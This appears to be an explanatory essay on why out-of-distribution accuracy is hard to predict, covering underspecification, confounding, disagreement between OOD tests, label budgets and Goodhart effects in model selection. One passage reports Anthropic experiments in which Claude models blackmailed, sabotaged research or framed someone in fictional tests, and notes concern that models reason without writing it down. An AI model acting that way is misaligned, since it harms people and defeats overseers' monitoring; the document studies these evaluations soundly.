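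Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built image data sets of this kind. In one of them, the colour, shape, size and orientation of a simple object each determine the label in training. The cues conflict in the test images, so a network's predictions there show which cue it has learned. The paper proves that if all combinations of cues are equally common in the test, a model that relies entirely on one cue is right 100% of the time when the labels follow that cue and 1/L of the time when they follow another, where L is the number of classes. With two classes, 1/L is 50%, which is model B's accuracy.

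### Adding unlabelled OOD data

A developer who has the unlabelled OOD photographs can see that shape and background now disagree in half of them, but cannot tell which one the labels follow. If the task is to sort birds, the labels follow the shape, and model A has 100% accuracy and model B 50%. If the task is to sort scenery, the labels follow the background and the accuracies are reversed. The ID data and the OOD inputs are the same in both cases.

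Any method that uses only these data must therefore give model A the same estimate in both cases. An estimate of 75% is wrong by 25 points in each case, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. Average thresholded confidence, which counts the predictions above a confidence threshold, gives both models an estimate of 100% because all their predictions are equally confident. In each case, this estimate is 50 points too high for one of the models.

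Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone knows the exact ID distribution of inputs and labels, and the exact OOD distribution of inputs. They can work out the OOD accuracy of every possible classifier if and only if this knowledge, together with their assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible p(y|x) on the OOD data.

Together, p(y|x) and the inputs determine every classifier's accuracy. Conversely, if two versions of p(y|x) are both consistent with the available data but differ on some inputs, no method can correctly estimate every classifier's accuracy. With two classes, a classifier could predict, on each of those inputs, the label that is less likely under the first version than under the second. Its error would be higher under the first version, but the available data would be the same under both, so no method could estimate its error correctly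 in both cases.

The theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, but the OOD accuracy of some particular classifiers can still be predictable. For example, a model that gives shape and background equal weight, and guesses when they disagree, has 75% accuracy whether the labels follow shape or background.

### Assumptions that make prediction possible

Prediction becomes possible under covariate shift, where p(y|x) stays fixed, provided that the ID data cover all the OOD inputs. OOD error is then a weighted average of errors on ID examples, with weights

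p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x).

The bird example violates the second condition, because no training photograph shows a bird on the wrong background. If 2% of the ID photographs did, model B's ID accuracy would fall to 98%, which would break the tie. The OOD estimate could still be noisy, because 20 out of 1,000 labelled ID photographs would determine half of it. If a model got half of these photographs right, those 20 alone would add a standard error of nearly 6 points.

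Assuming label shift also lets us estimate OOD error. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. We can then usually work out the new proportions from the OOD inputs and reweight the classes to get the OOD error.

The two assumptions can lead to very different answers for the same data. In a new example, half the ID photographs show waterbirds, and water is visible in 90% of the waterbird photographs and 30% of the landbird ones. A classifier that predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water has an ID error of 20%. Water is visible in 84% of the OOD photographs.

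- Under label shift, the extra water means that 90% of the birds are now waterbirds. The error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%.
- Under covariate shift, 25% of the birds photographed with water are still landbirds, and 12.5% of those without it are waterbirds. The error is 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5% = 23%.

So the classifier has become either much better or slightly worse, and we can't tell which from the inputs. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves. They state that the two errors differ for every classifier, but the errors are equal when the ID classes are balanced and the boundary is halfway between the curves. Their conclusion only requires that the errors differ for some classifiers, as they do here.

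*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify which mechanism has changed. It separates real changes in a population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs, because either can produce the same observed shift. In tests on real data with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved estimates of current performance.

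A weaker assumption can still give a bound. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) assume a limit on how strongly unobserved variables affect the result, and derive a bound on a language model's worst-case performance. Similarly, if the labels follow the background in at most a fifth of the photographs where the two features disagree, model A's accuracy is at least 90%. Both bounds are guaranteed only if the assumed limits are correct.

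Data from several sources can also show which feature is stable. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes an artificial data set in which the target equals a real feature plus noise, and a spurious feature equals the target plus more noise. The real feature and the first noise term have the same variance, which changes between sources. Regressing the target on the real feature gives a slope of 1 in every source, while regressing it on the spurious feature gives a slope of 0.67 when that variance is 1 and 0.89 when it is 4. In the bird example, several sources would help only if the link between bird and background were weaker in at least one of them.

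### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out ID data. Some of these models may do well on OOD data, but ID accuracy doesn't identify them. They distinguish this from cases where a model must use the wrong feature to get the best ID accuracy. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they consider cancerous. If the marks carry information that the rest of the image lacks, the model with the best ID accuracy has to use them, and retraining it with a new random seed will not help.

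A simple epidemic model shows how this can happen. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that people stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day for both (β = 0.3, D = 10) and (β = 0.7, D = 2), so early case counts can't be used to distinguish the two settings. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected under the first setting and about 5% under the second.

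To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. For larger networks pretrained on about 300 million images, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on images with altered contrast. In both kinds of network, accuracy on ordinary images correlated weakly with accuracy on corrupted images, and the confidence intervals for the correlations included zero.

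The problem also affects linear models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different set of variants to represent groups of closely correlated ones. The models did about equally well on British patients, and their ranking on those patients was only weakly correlated with their ranking on other patients (Spearman correlation 0.135).

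They also analysed a simplified network whose first layer stays random. Two such networks with different first layers have the same ID error, but a small shift designed against one of them can triple that network's error while barely affecting the other's. A shift designed against the second network would do the reverse, so no single ranking of the two networks can be right for both shifts.

These experiments compare ID and OOD performance but don't show whether sharpness or norms could have identified the copies that did better OOD. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested sharpness on 50 copies of BERT with nearly equal ID accuracy, and it didn't reliably identify the copies with better OOD performance.

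One response to underspecification is to test models for more than ID accuracy. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, discusses testing models on patient subgroups and shifted data, and editing inputs to see how predictions change. Another response is to keep several models instead of choosing one. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) adapts a varied set of models to unlabelled test images, and reports accuracy gains of about 3% over an existing method on corrupted images.

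### Real features are not mirror images

Real features are rarely as symmetric as those in the bird example. A bird's shape is more complicated than the colour of water, so a network that uses shape will probably have a different norm, sharpness or margin from one that uses the background. A measure could then give some information about which feature a network uses.

Experiments by Scimeca and colleagues support this. When colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label equally well in training, three very different architectures relied mostly on colour. Colour was also the simplest cue by their estimate, since a network needed about 1,200 parameters to learn it, compared with 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. In plots of the loss, solutions based on colour lay in wider, flatter valleys than solutions based on orientation.

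Flatness can help to show whether a network uses a simple cue, but not whether that cue is the right one. For example, if the flatter solution sorts objects by colour, it is correct when the task is to sort by colour, but when the task is to sort by orientation, it fails once the two cues disagree. The sign of the correlation between flatness and OOD accuracy therefore depends on the task.

A model with a larger margin can also do worse out of distribution. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study tasks where the real feature predicts every label correctly and a spurious feature predicts most of them. In one experiment, they used a margin-maximising method to train linear classifiers on handwritten digits with an added spurious feature. The more reliable the spurious feature was in the training data, the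 lower the accuracy was on test data where that feature's relation to the label was reversed.

This happens partly because few training examples contradict the spurious feature. A smaller set of points usually leaves a wider gap, so these examples are easier to separate than the many that fit the feature. The classifier can therefore increase its margin by relying on the spurious feature for the majority, while still using the real feature enough to classify the exceptions correctly. A classifier that ignored the spurious feature would have a smaller margin but do better on the reversed data. Even without this effect, stopping gradient descent after a limited time can leave some weight on the spurious feature.

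On real data, a measure can often distinguish between models, but it doesn't always favour the better one. A developer who knows that the intended feature is simple has a reason to prefer flat solutions. Without that knowledge, the developer risks relying on a measure that worked on one task but ranks models in the wrong order on the next.

### Pooling different architectures

A correlation can also be misleading because of how researchers combine their models. In this invented example, higher values of the measure are supposed to mean higher error.

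| Networks | Measure | OOD error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 10%, 9%, 8% | −1 |
| Architecture 2 | 11, 12, 13 | 30%, 29%, 28% | −1 |
| All six | | | 0.2 |

Within each architecture, the measure puts all three pairs in the wrong order. But it correctly orders all nine pairs that have one network from each architecture, because architecture 2 has both higher values and higher errors. Tau for the whole pool is therefore (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. The linear correlation, which also reflects the size of the differences, is 0.97.

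How useful the measure is depends on which networks the developer is choosing between. It correctly favours architecture 1, but a developer who has already settled on that architecture and trusts the measure would pick the worst of its three networks. Normalised regret over all six networks would not reveal this. The chosen network has an error of 10%, the best 8% and the worst 30%, so regret is only 0.09, whereas it is 1 among the three networks of architecture 1.

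A trend in pooled data can reverse within subgroups, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) found a case among about 150 networks from a competition on predicting generalisation. On one of the two tasks, networks with smaller spectral norms had higher test accuracy when all depths were pooled, but among networks of the same depth, larger norms generally went with higher accuracy.

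A second measure, which describes how quickly the number of large eigenvalues in a layer's weight matrix falls off, showed the opposite pattern. Lower values went with better networks at each depth, but with worse networks when networks of different depths were pooled. Multiplying the two measures layer by layer gave a combined measure without this reversal. These results concern ID test accuracy, but pooling can distort OOD comparisons in the same way.

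### Confounding by hyperparameters

Depth is an example of a confounder, something that affects both the measure and performance. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two explanations for a correlation between a measure and generalisation. A hyperparameter may change the measure, which in turn changes generalisation, or it may change both separately, in which case changing the measure alone would not affect generalisation. To distinguish these explanations, they test whether the measure and generalisation are still related after accounting for the hyperparameters.

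A confounded measure can still be useful for prediction. If a higher learning rate lowers both sharpness and error, then among networks trained at different learning rates, those with lower sharpness will have lower error, even if sharpness isn't the cause. But this only works while the learning rate has the same effect on error, and a distribution shift can change that effect.

| Learning rate | Sharpness | ID error | OOD error |
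|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 12% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8% | 30% |

In this invented pool, the same sharpness values have a tau of 1 with ID error and −1 with OOD error. The learning rate probably had a similar effect on the networks fine-tuned from CLIP. If every network had the same learning rate, the correlation in the table could disappear.

### Narrow and wide ranges of models

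As with ID accuracy, any measure's correlation with OOD accuracy weakens when the models are similar. If the linear correlation is r over a varied pool, then in a subset where the measure's spread is only k times as large, with the same scatter around the line, it becomes

rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.38 if the spread is a fifth as large.

Noise in the measure weakens the correlation further. If half the variation in measured ID accuracy comes from the random choice of test images, even a perfect relation with OOD accuracy would show up as a correlation of only about 0.71. D'Amour and colleagues found that ImageNet copies that differed only in their seed varied in ID accuracy about as much as randomly distributed errors would produce (p = 0.20). There was almost no real variation in ID accuracy, so it couldn't have predicted much. The result is good evidence that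 ID accuracy can't be used to choose between such copies, but it is weak evidence about more varied models.

Adding unusual models to the pool can make a measure look more useful than it is. Jiang and colleagues warn against pools that include networks trained with different shares of random labels. A measure that only detects how much a network has memorised could rank those networks very well, but be of no use to a developer whose candidates were all trained on ordinary labels.

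### Label noise

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy, as they did for coloured digits. *Accuracy on the wrong line* reports the same reversal in a test of more than 400 networks on satellite images whose region correlates with the label. The reversal appeared when about half the labels were corrupted and the networks fitted all of them. The spurious correlation alone did not cause it when the labels were clean.

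According to the paper, a network can't learn a wrong label from features that predict the class, so it memorises the mislabelled example using irrelevant features. The weights on these features may do little harm on ID data. But if a shift changes the features in a direction that opposes the weights, many small effects add up.

For a linear classifier that uses n irrelevant features, the paper proves that the shift turns a correct positive prediction into an error with probability at least

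1 − exp(−n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)).

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of the weights on the irrelevant features, γ is how strongly the average shift opposes those weights, σ limits the shift's randomness, and C is the highest score before the shift. The bound applies when C is at most nτγ. With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 20, the probability is at least 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100.

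More data can make this worse. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger data set contains more of them, and the model must use more irrelevant features to memorise them. In the paper's linear experiments with noisy labels, adding data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

Wrong labels in the OOD test data usually have a milder effect. If 10% of the labels in a two-class test are flipped at random, a true difference of 5 points between two models shrinks to 4 on average, so sampling noise can more easily reverse the models' order. Systematic mistakes are more serious. If the labellers relied on the background themselves, model B would appear more accurate than model A.

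## Does a result on one OOD test carry over to another?

Researchers can only check a measure against the OOD tests they have, but developers need it to work on whatever data the model is used on. If the same models do well on every OOD test, a measure that predicts one result will probably predict the others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) looked for such agreement between tests of language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* and found no consistent pattern.

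### Seven tests of the same task

Boglioni and colleagues studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took eight public data sets and removed the pairs labelled "neutral", so that every question had a yes-or-no answer and guessing would be right half the time. They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2, both openly available language model families. Each run used 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI, whose sentences are based on image captions, or MNLI. They used the other seven data sets as OOD tests.

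The table shows results for models trained on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. The two models shown are the largest of each family and had similar ID accuracy (96.1% for OPT 30B and 98.0% for OLMo2 32B). The last column is Spearman's rho between ID and OOD accuracy over all seven models, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

| OOD test | Content | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B | Rho with ID accuracy |
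|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% | 0.93 |
| RTE | General examples | 70.7% | 70.9% | 0.86 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% | 0.54 |
| ANLI | Examples people wrote to fool earlier models | 53.0% | 65.4% | 0.31 |
| HANS | Cases where three simple heuristics fail | 58.8% | 66.7% | 0.29 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% | −0.04 |
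| PAWS | Misleading paraphrases with reordered words | 49.7% | 69.6% | −0.11 |

OPT 30B did well on MNLI but no better than guessing on PAWS. It scored 16 points higher than OLMo2 32B on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, so someone using only one of these tests would choose a different model depending on the test.

How good a measure looks also depends on the OOD test. ID accuracy appears to predict OOD accuracy very well on MNLI but not at all on PAWS. Seven models are too few to trust the smaller correlations, and part of the contrast comes from pooling two model families. All four OPT models scored close to 50% on PAWS, so their order there is mostly noise, while the three OLMo2 models rank in the same order on PAWS as on ID data. Still, a researcher who had only one of these tests could not have known how unusual its result was.

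### Removing the effect of ID accuracy

Comparing different models can also make OOD tests seem to agree more than they do, because a larger or better-trained model tends to do better on most of them. To check how well each pair of OOD tests agreed, Boglioni and colleagues therefore compared checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run and removed the part of each OOD result that ID accuracy could explain.

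1. Measure accuracy on the ID data and on both OOD tests at many checkpoints.
2. For each OOD test, fit a curve that predicts its accuracy from ID accuracy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy at each checkpoint. The remainder, or residual, is positive if the checkpoint did better on that test than its ID accuracy would suggest.
4. Compute the linear correlation between the residuals for the two tests.

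The result is the partial correlation between the tests. Here is an invented run with five checkpoints, using straight lines for the predictions.

| ID accuracy | Test A | Predicted | Residual | Test B | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 55% | +1 | 53% | 52% | +1 |
| 60% | 58% | 60% | −2 | 57% | 56% | +1 |
| 70% | 65% | 65% | 0 | 58% | 60% | −2 |
| 80% | 72% | 70% | +2 | 61% | 64% | −3 |
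| 90% | 74% | 75% | −1 | 71% | 68% | +3 |

Accuracy on tests A and B rises together, with a correlation of 0.87. But the residuals after accounting for ID accuracy have a correlation of −0.65, so a checkpoint that does better on test A than its ID accuracy predicts tends to do worse than predicted on test B. Using test A to choose between checkpoints with similar ID accuracy would therefore tend to select the one that does worse on test B.

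In the real runs, the partial correlations followed no general rule. Two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models. Training on MNLI instead of SNLI made little difference overall, and neither did fitting straight lines instead of flexible curves. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that agreement between two OOD tests seems to depend on the model and the training data, not only on the tests.

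Some of these sign changes are probably noise. OPT models stayed near 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so their residuals on those tests are almost entirely chance variation, and correlations with those residuals can have either sign. Successive checkpoints also resemble each other, so a run provides fewer independent observations than it has checkpoints.

A drift towards answering "yes" could have a similar effect. It would raise accuracy on tests where "yes" is usually correct and lower it on tests where "no" is, even if the model's grasp of the task had not changed. The partial correlation between one test of each kind would then be negative, but it would reflect their label proportions more than the model's ability to generalise. The study didn't separate this possibility from the others.

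The lack of a trend with size is also weak evidence, because larger models didn't consistently score higher even on ID data. With 128 MNLI examples, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 reached 61.2%, compared with 75.1% for the 7-billion one. With 32 examples, several models had barely learned the task.

The results cover only one task, at most 128 training examples, and models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test data before fine-tuning.

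Wenzel and colleagues found that a network's average performance on other OOD data sets predicted its performance on a new one. This need not conflict with the results above, because their study averaged over several data sets and compared separately trained networks. An average can be informative even if results on many individual pairs of data sets disagree, and differences between separately trained networks are often larger and more stable than differences between checkpoints.

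### How well a measure can transfer between tests

If two OOD tests rank models differently, even a perfect measure for one of them will be imperfect for the other. Suppose that, over some pool of models, a measure has a correlation of r with accuracy on test A, and accuracy on test A has a correlation of c with accuracy on test B. The measure's correlation with accuracy on test B must then lie between

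rc − √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)) and rc + √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)).

The table shows this range for a measure with a correlation of 0.9 on test A, which is better than almost any in the studies so far.

| Correlation between the tests | Lowest possible on test B | Highest possible on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 0 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| −0.5 | −0.83 | −0.07 |

Suppose a measure has a positive correlation r with results on test A, and results on tests A and B have a positive correlation c. The measure is certain to correlate positively with results on test B only if r² + c² is greater than 1. If both correlations are 0.7, the sum is 0.98, and the measure's correlation with results on test B could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 1.

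The same formula applies to partial correlations. Boglioni and colleagues found that c can be small or negative after controlling for ID accuracy. When it is, evidence that a measure improves predictions beyond ID accuracy on one OOD test gives little reason to expect it to do so on another.

Disagreement between tests also limits any measure that gives each model one fixed score. If models' results on two tests have correlation c, the highest correlation such a measure can have with both at once is √((1 + c)/2). This is 0.71 if the tests are uncorrelated and 0.5 if c is −0.5. The limit applies to sharpness however it is defined, because a model's sharpness doesn't depend on the test. Measures that use unlabelled OOD inputs can exceed the limit, because their values change with the test.

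### When an improvement stays on one test

Researchers also use OOD tests to judge whether a change improves a model, and the answer can differ between tests that look very similar. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked models that process both images and text whether a given object appeared in a photograph. They counted an object as OOD if it fit poorly with the rest of the scene or looked unusual, and they used two automatic scoring models to find such cases. Cases that both scoring models flagged went into a hard test set, and cases that only one flagged went into an easier set.

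Most of the models tested were 20 to 30% less accurate on the hard set than on ID data. Asking a model to reason step by step raised accuracy on the hard set by about 10% for Gemini and two versions of InternVL. The same instruction lowered accuracy on the easier set by an average of 2 to 3%. Both sets come from the same photo collections and the same procedure, so a developer who had seen results only from the hard set would have expected the instruction to help on the easier one too.

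Training a model to behave well raises the same question, because developers can test only a few of the situations it will meet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in the company's Claude language models (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). They placed Claude in three fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The score was the share of cases in which Claude did so, averaged over the three situations.

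Before any extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which an assistant did not take the unethical option lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts, with 85 million tokens (pieces of text), lowered it to about 1%.

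Another data set was much less like the test. In it, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the assistant has no chance to take an unethical action itself. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as the 85 million tokens of test-like transcripts.

Training on test-like situations and training on advice led to nearly equal scores on the original test, but the improvement did not carry over equally to other tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of those audits.

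Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. Its training included situations like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Training data that differ from the test are not enough on their own. In the full procedure used by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), and the misbehaviour rate fell to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a great deal, and the experiment doesn't show that data further from the test are better in general.

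In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also lowered the blackmail rate on the test, from 65% to 19%, although the training material was not about blackmail. In further experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

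The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a smaller experiment by a team led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The team trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to affordability. It then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences. The first copy took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. A test of cheese preferences could not have predicted this difference.

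The team's main experiment also shows that a result can depend heavily on the model. Training on explanations of the intended values lowered misbehaviour from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. Deliberative alignment, an existing method, lowered it to 14% in Qwen3-32B but only to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B.

However, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that training meant to align Claude frequently fails to carry over, and that attempts to shape its character often affect only a narrow range of contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which the effects of some training data carried over to some tests. Anthropic's interpretability team now works partly on anticipating how training will affect a model's behaviour. Lindsey also reports a growing concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down,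 which would make problems harder to spot in their outputs.

The audits are also a finite set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. Their experiments also come from one company and mostly use two sizes of model. The experiments do show why a test loses value as evidence once developers train on similar cases. The test becomes ID data, and a good score no longer indicates what the model will do elsewhere.

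### What 400 labels can settle

For a single known shift, labelled examples give an answer that doesn't depend on any measure. If a model has accuracy a on n randomly chosen OOD examples, the 95% interval is approximately

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

An accuracy of 80% measured on 400 examples has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.9 points. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points takes about 1,500 examples, and narrowing it to 1 point takes about 6,100.

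Comparing two models takes fewer labels if both are tested on the same examples. Suppose only the first model is right on 8% of the examples and only the second is right on 4%, so the first is 4 points more accurate. With 400 shared examples, the interval for the difference is plus or minus 3.4 points, which just excludes zero. With 400 separate examples for each model, the interval would be about plus or minus 5.5 points, which is too wide to tell which model is better.

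If a model doesn't misbehave in any of 400 independent test cases, its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. But this limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, so the model could misbehave far more often in other situations.

More labels from the same source can't remove this uncertainty. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 80% over all the shifts it might meet, with a standard deviation of 10 points from one shift to another. This is not an extreme assumption, since the accuracy of OPT 30B on the seven language tests has a standard deviation of 14 points. If a developer samples K shifts at random and labels m examples from each, the standard error of the estimated average, in percentage points, is about

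√((10² + 1600/m) / K).

| How the labels are spread | Standard error of average accuracy across shifts |
|---|---|
| 400 from one shift | 10.2 points |
| Unlimited labels from one shift | 10.0 points |
| 100 from each of 4 shifts | 5.4 points |
| 20 from each of 20 shifts | 3.0 points |

Increasing the number of labels on one shift from 400 to unlimited barely reduces the error, while spreading the same 400 labels over 20 shifts cuts it by about 70%. The calculation assumes the sampled shifts are typical of those the model will be used on. Developers can rarely guarantee this, because they tend to collect data from the hospitals or cameras that are easiest to reach.

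The best way to spread labels also depends on the decision. A hospital that will use a model only on its own scans should label those scans. A company that will sell the model to many hospitals has more reason to sample widely, and it should look at each hospital's result as well as the average. With 100 labels per hospital, each estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is too wide to detect a 5-point drop but narrow enough to detect a drop from 86% to 50%, the difference between OPT 30B's results on MNLI and PAWS.

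## What happens when a measure is used to select or train models?

Developers can rarely label data from every shift that will affect a model, so they may use a measure in place of some of the tests they can't run. They can use it to choose among trained models, or they can train models to do well on it.

### How much selection can gain

Suppose that a measure and OOD accuracy are jointly normal over a pool of models, with correlation r. If we express both in standard deviations from their averages, with higher values of the measure predicting better models, then

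OOD accuracy = r × measure + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where the noise is independent of the measure and averages zero. The noise also averages zero for the model with the highest measure. If E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the best of n models by the measure therefore has an expected OOD accuracy of r × E(n) standard deviations above average. For 100 models, E(n) is about 2.5.

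The table applies this to 100 models whose OOD accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Correlation r | Expected gain in standard deviations | Expected accuracy of the chosen model | Chance that it is worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 82.5% | almost 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 78.8% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 75.0% | 14% |
| 0.12 | 0.3 | 71.5% | 38% |

The three lower values are close to the correlations Vedantam and colleagues found between OOD error and each of ID error, the path norm and sharpness. Even a weak measure is better than a random choice if its correlation has the right sign. But if r is −0.4, the same procedure picks a model one standard deviation below average.

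Training more candidates is an inefficient way to make up for a weak measure, because E(n) grows very slowly. With r = 0.4, it would take about 100,000 models to match the gain from 100 models with r = 0.7.

Combining ID accuracy with a second measure also helps little unless the second measure adds a lot of new information. If ID accuracy has a correlation of 0.7 with OOD accuracy and the second measure has a partial correlation of 0.3, the best weighted sum of the two has a correlation of 0.73 with OOD accuracy. In the pool above, that raises the expected accuracy of the chosen model by only 0.4 points.

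The chosen model's accuracy will usually be less exceptional than its measure suggests. If the measure and accuracy have a correlation of r = 0.4, a chosen model whose measure is 2.5 standard deviations above average has an expected accuracy only one standard deviation above average. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four forms of the law and call this one regressional. The measure is still useful in this case, but the top-ranked model ranks first partly by chance.

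### The selection rule can change the winner

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, the DomainBed study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its hyperparameters. They tried 20 random settings of each method and picked one by three different rules:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
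- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains without one of the training domains, tests on it, repeats this for each training domain and averages the results.
- **Test-domain validation** uses labelled data from the test domain. The paper treats it as an oracle, because a developer would not have these data.

The table shows average OOD accuracy over seven data sets for ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), CORAL and MMD. CORAL and MMD are designed to make the features of different domains similar, CORAL by matching their means and covariances and MMD by reducing their maximum mean discrepancy.

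| Selection rule | Ordinary training | IRM | CORAL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 66.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 69.4% |

CORAL had the highest accuracy of the nine methods under the first rule, training-domain validation, and MMD had the highest under the other two. IRM ranked eighth under the first rule and second under the third, test-domain validation. The differences are small, and most of IRM's rise comes from a single data set, Colored MNIST, which contains digits whose colour is a spurious feature. On that data set, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% with test-domain validation, compared with 51.8% and 52.0% with training-domain validation. On the other six data sets, IRM was about 1.8 points behind ordinary training even with test-domain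 validation.

Some IRM settings reduced reliance on colour, but selecting models by ID accuracy missed them because a network that uses colour does better on the training domains. A training method can therefore look useless only because developers have no good way to choose its settings.

### Why training on a measure is riskier

Selection leaves the models unchanged, so a correlation found across similar models is relevant evidence. Training on a measure changes the models, and the correlation may then no longer hold, for two reasons that correspond to two more forms of Goodhart's law.

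In the causal form, the measure and performance are correlated only because something else, such as the learning rate, affects both. Penalising sharpness may then reduce sharpness without changing the error.

In the extremal form, optimisation reaches models unlike any that researchers tested the measure on. An extreme example is a network whose weights are all zero. Its loss barely changes when its weights change slightly, and its features are identical for all images, whatever their domain. It is therefore ideal in flatness, invariance and small divergence, but its predictions are no better than chance. The training loss normally keeps a network away from this solution, but a heavy enough penalty can outweigh the loss.

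The fourth form, adversarial Goodhart, involves someone with other goals who manipulates the measure. It does not arise in the experiments below.

The table compares five training methods on the five DomainBed data sets of natural images and drawings. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, ran SAM and their own method, SWAD, and took the other results from DomainBed. They also reran ordinary training, with three times as many steps on DomainNet, the largest data set. This alone raised DomainNet accuracy from 40.9% to 44.0%, so the rerun is the right baseline for SAM and SWAD.

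| Method | What it targets | Average OOD accuracy | Ordinary training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | Flatness | 66.9% | 64.2% | +2.7 points |
| CORAL | Small divergence | 64.5% | 63.3% | +1.2 |
| SAM | Flatness | 64.5% | 64.2% | +0.3 |
| DANN | Small divergence | 62.6% | 63.3% | −0.7 |
| IRM | Invariance | 61.6% | 63.3% | −1.7 |

The paper's headline gain for SWAD is 3.6 points, because it uses the lower baseline.

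### Flatness: SAM and SWAD

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the training loss L(w) with the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Suppose one valley has a minimum loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, and another has a minimum loss of 0 and a curvature of 100. With ρ = 0.1, the highest nearby loss is 0.105 for the first valley and 0.5 for the second. SAM's objective is therefore lower in the first valley, although the ordinary training loss is lower in the second.

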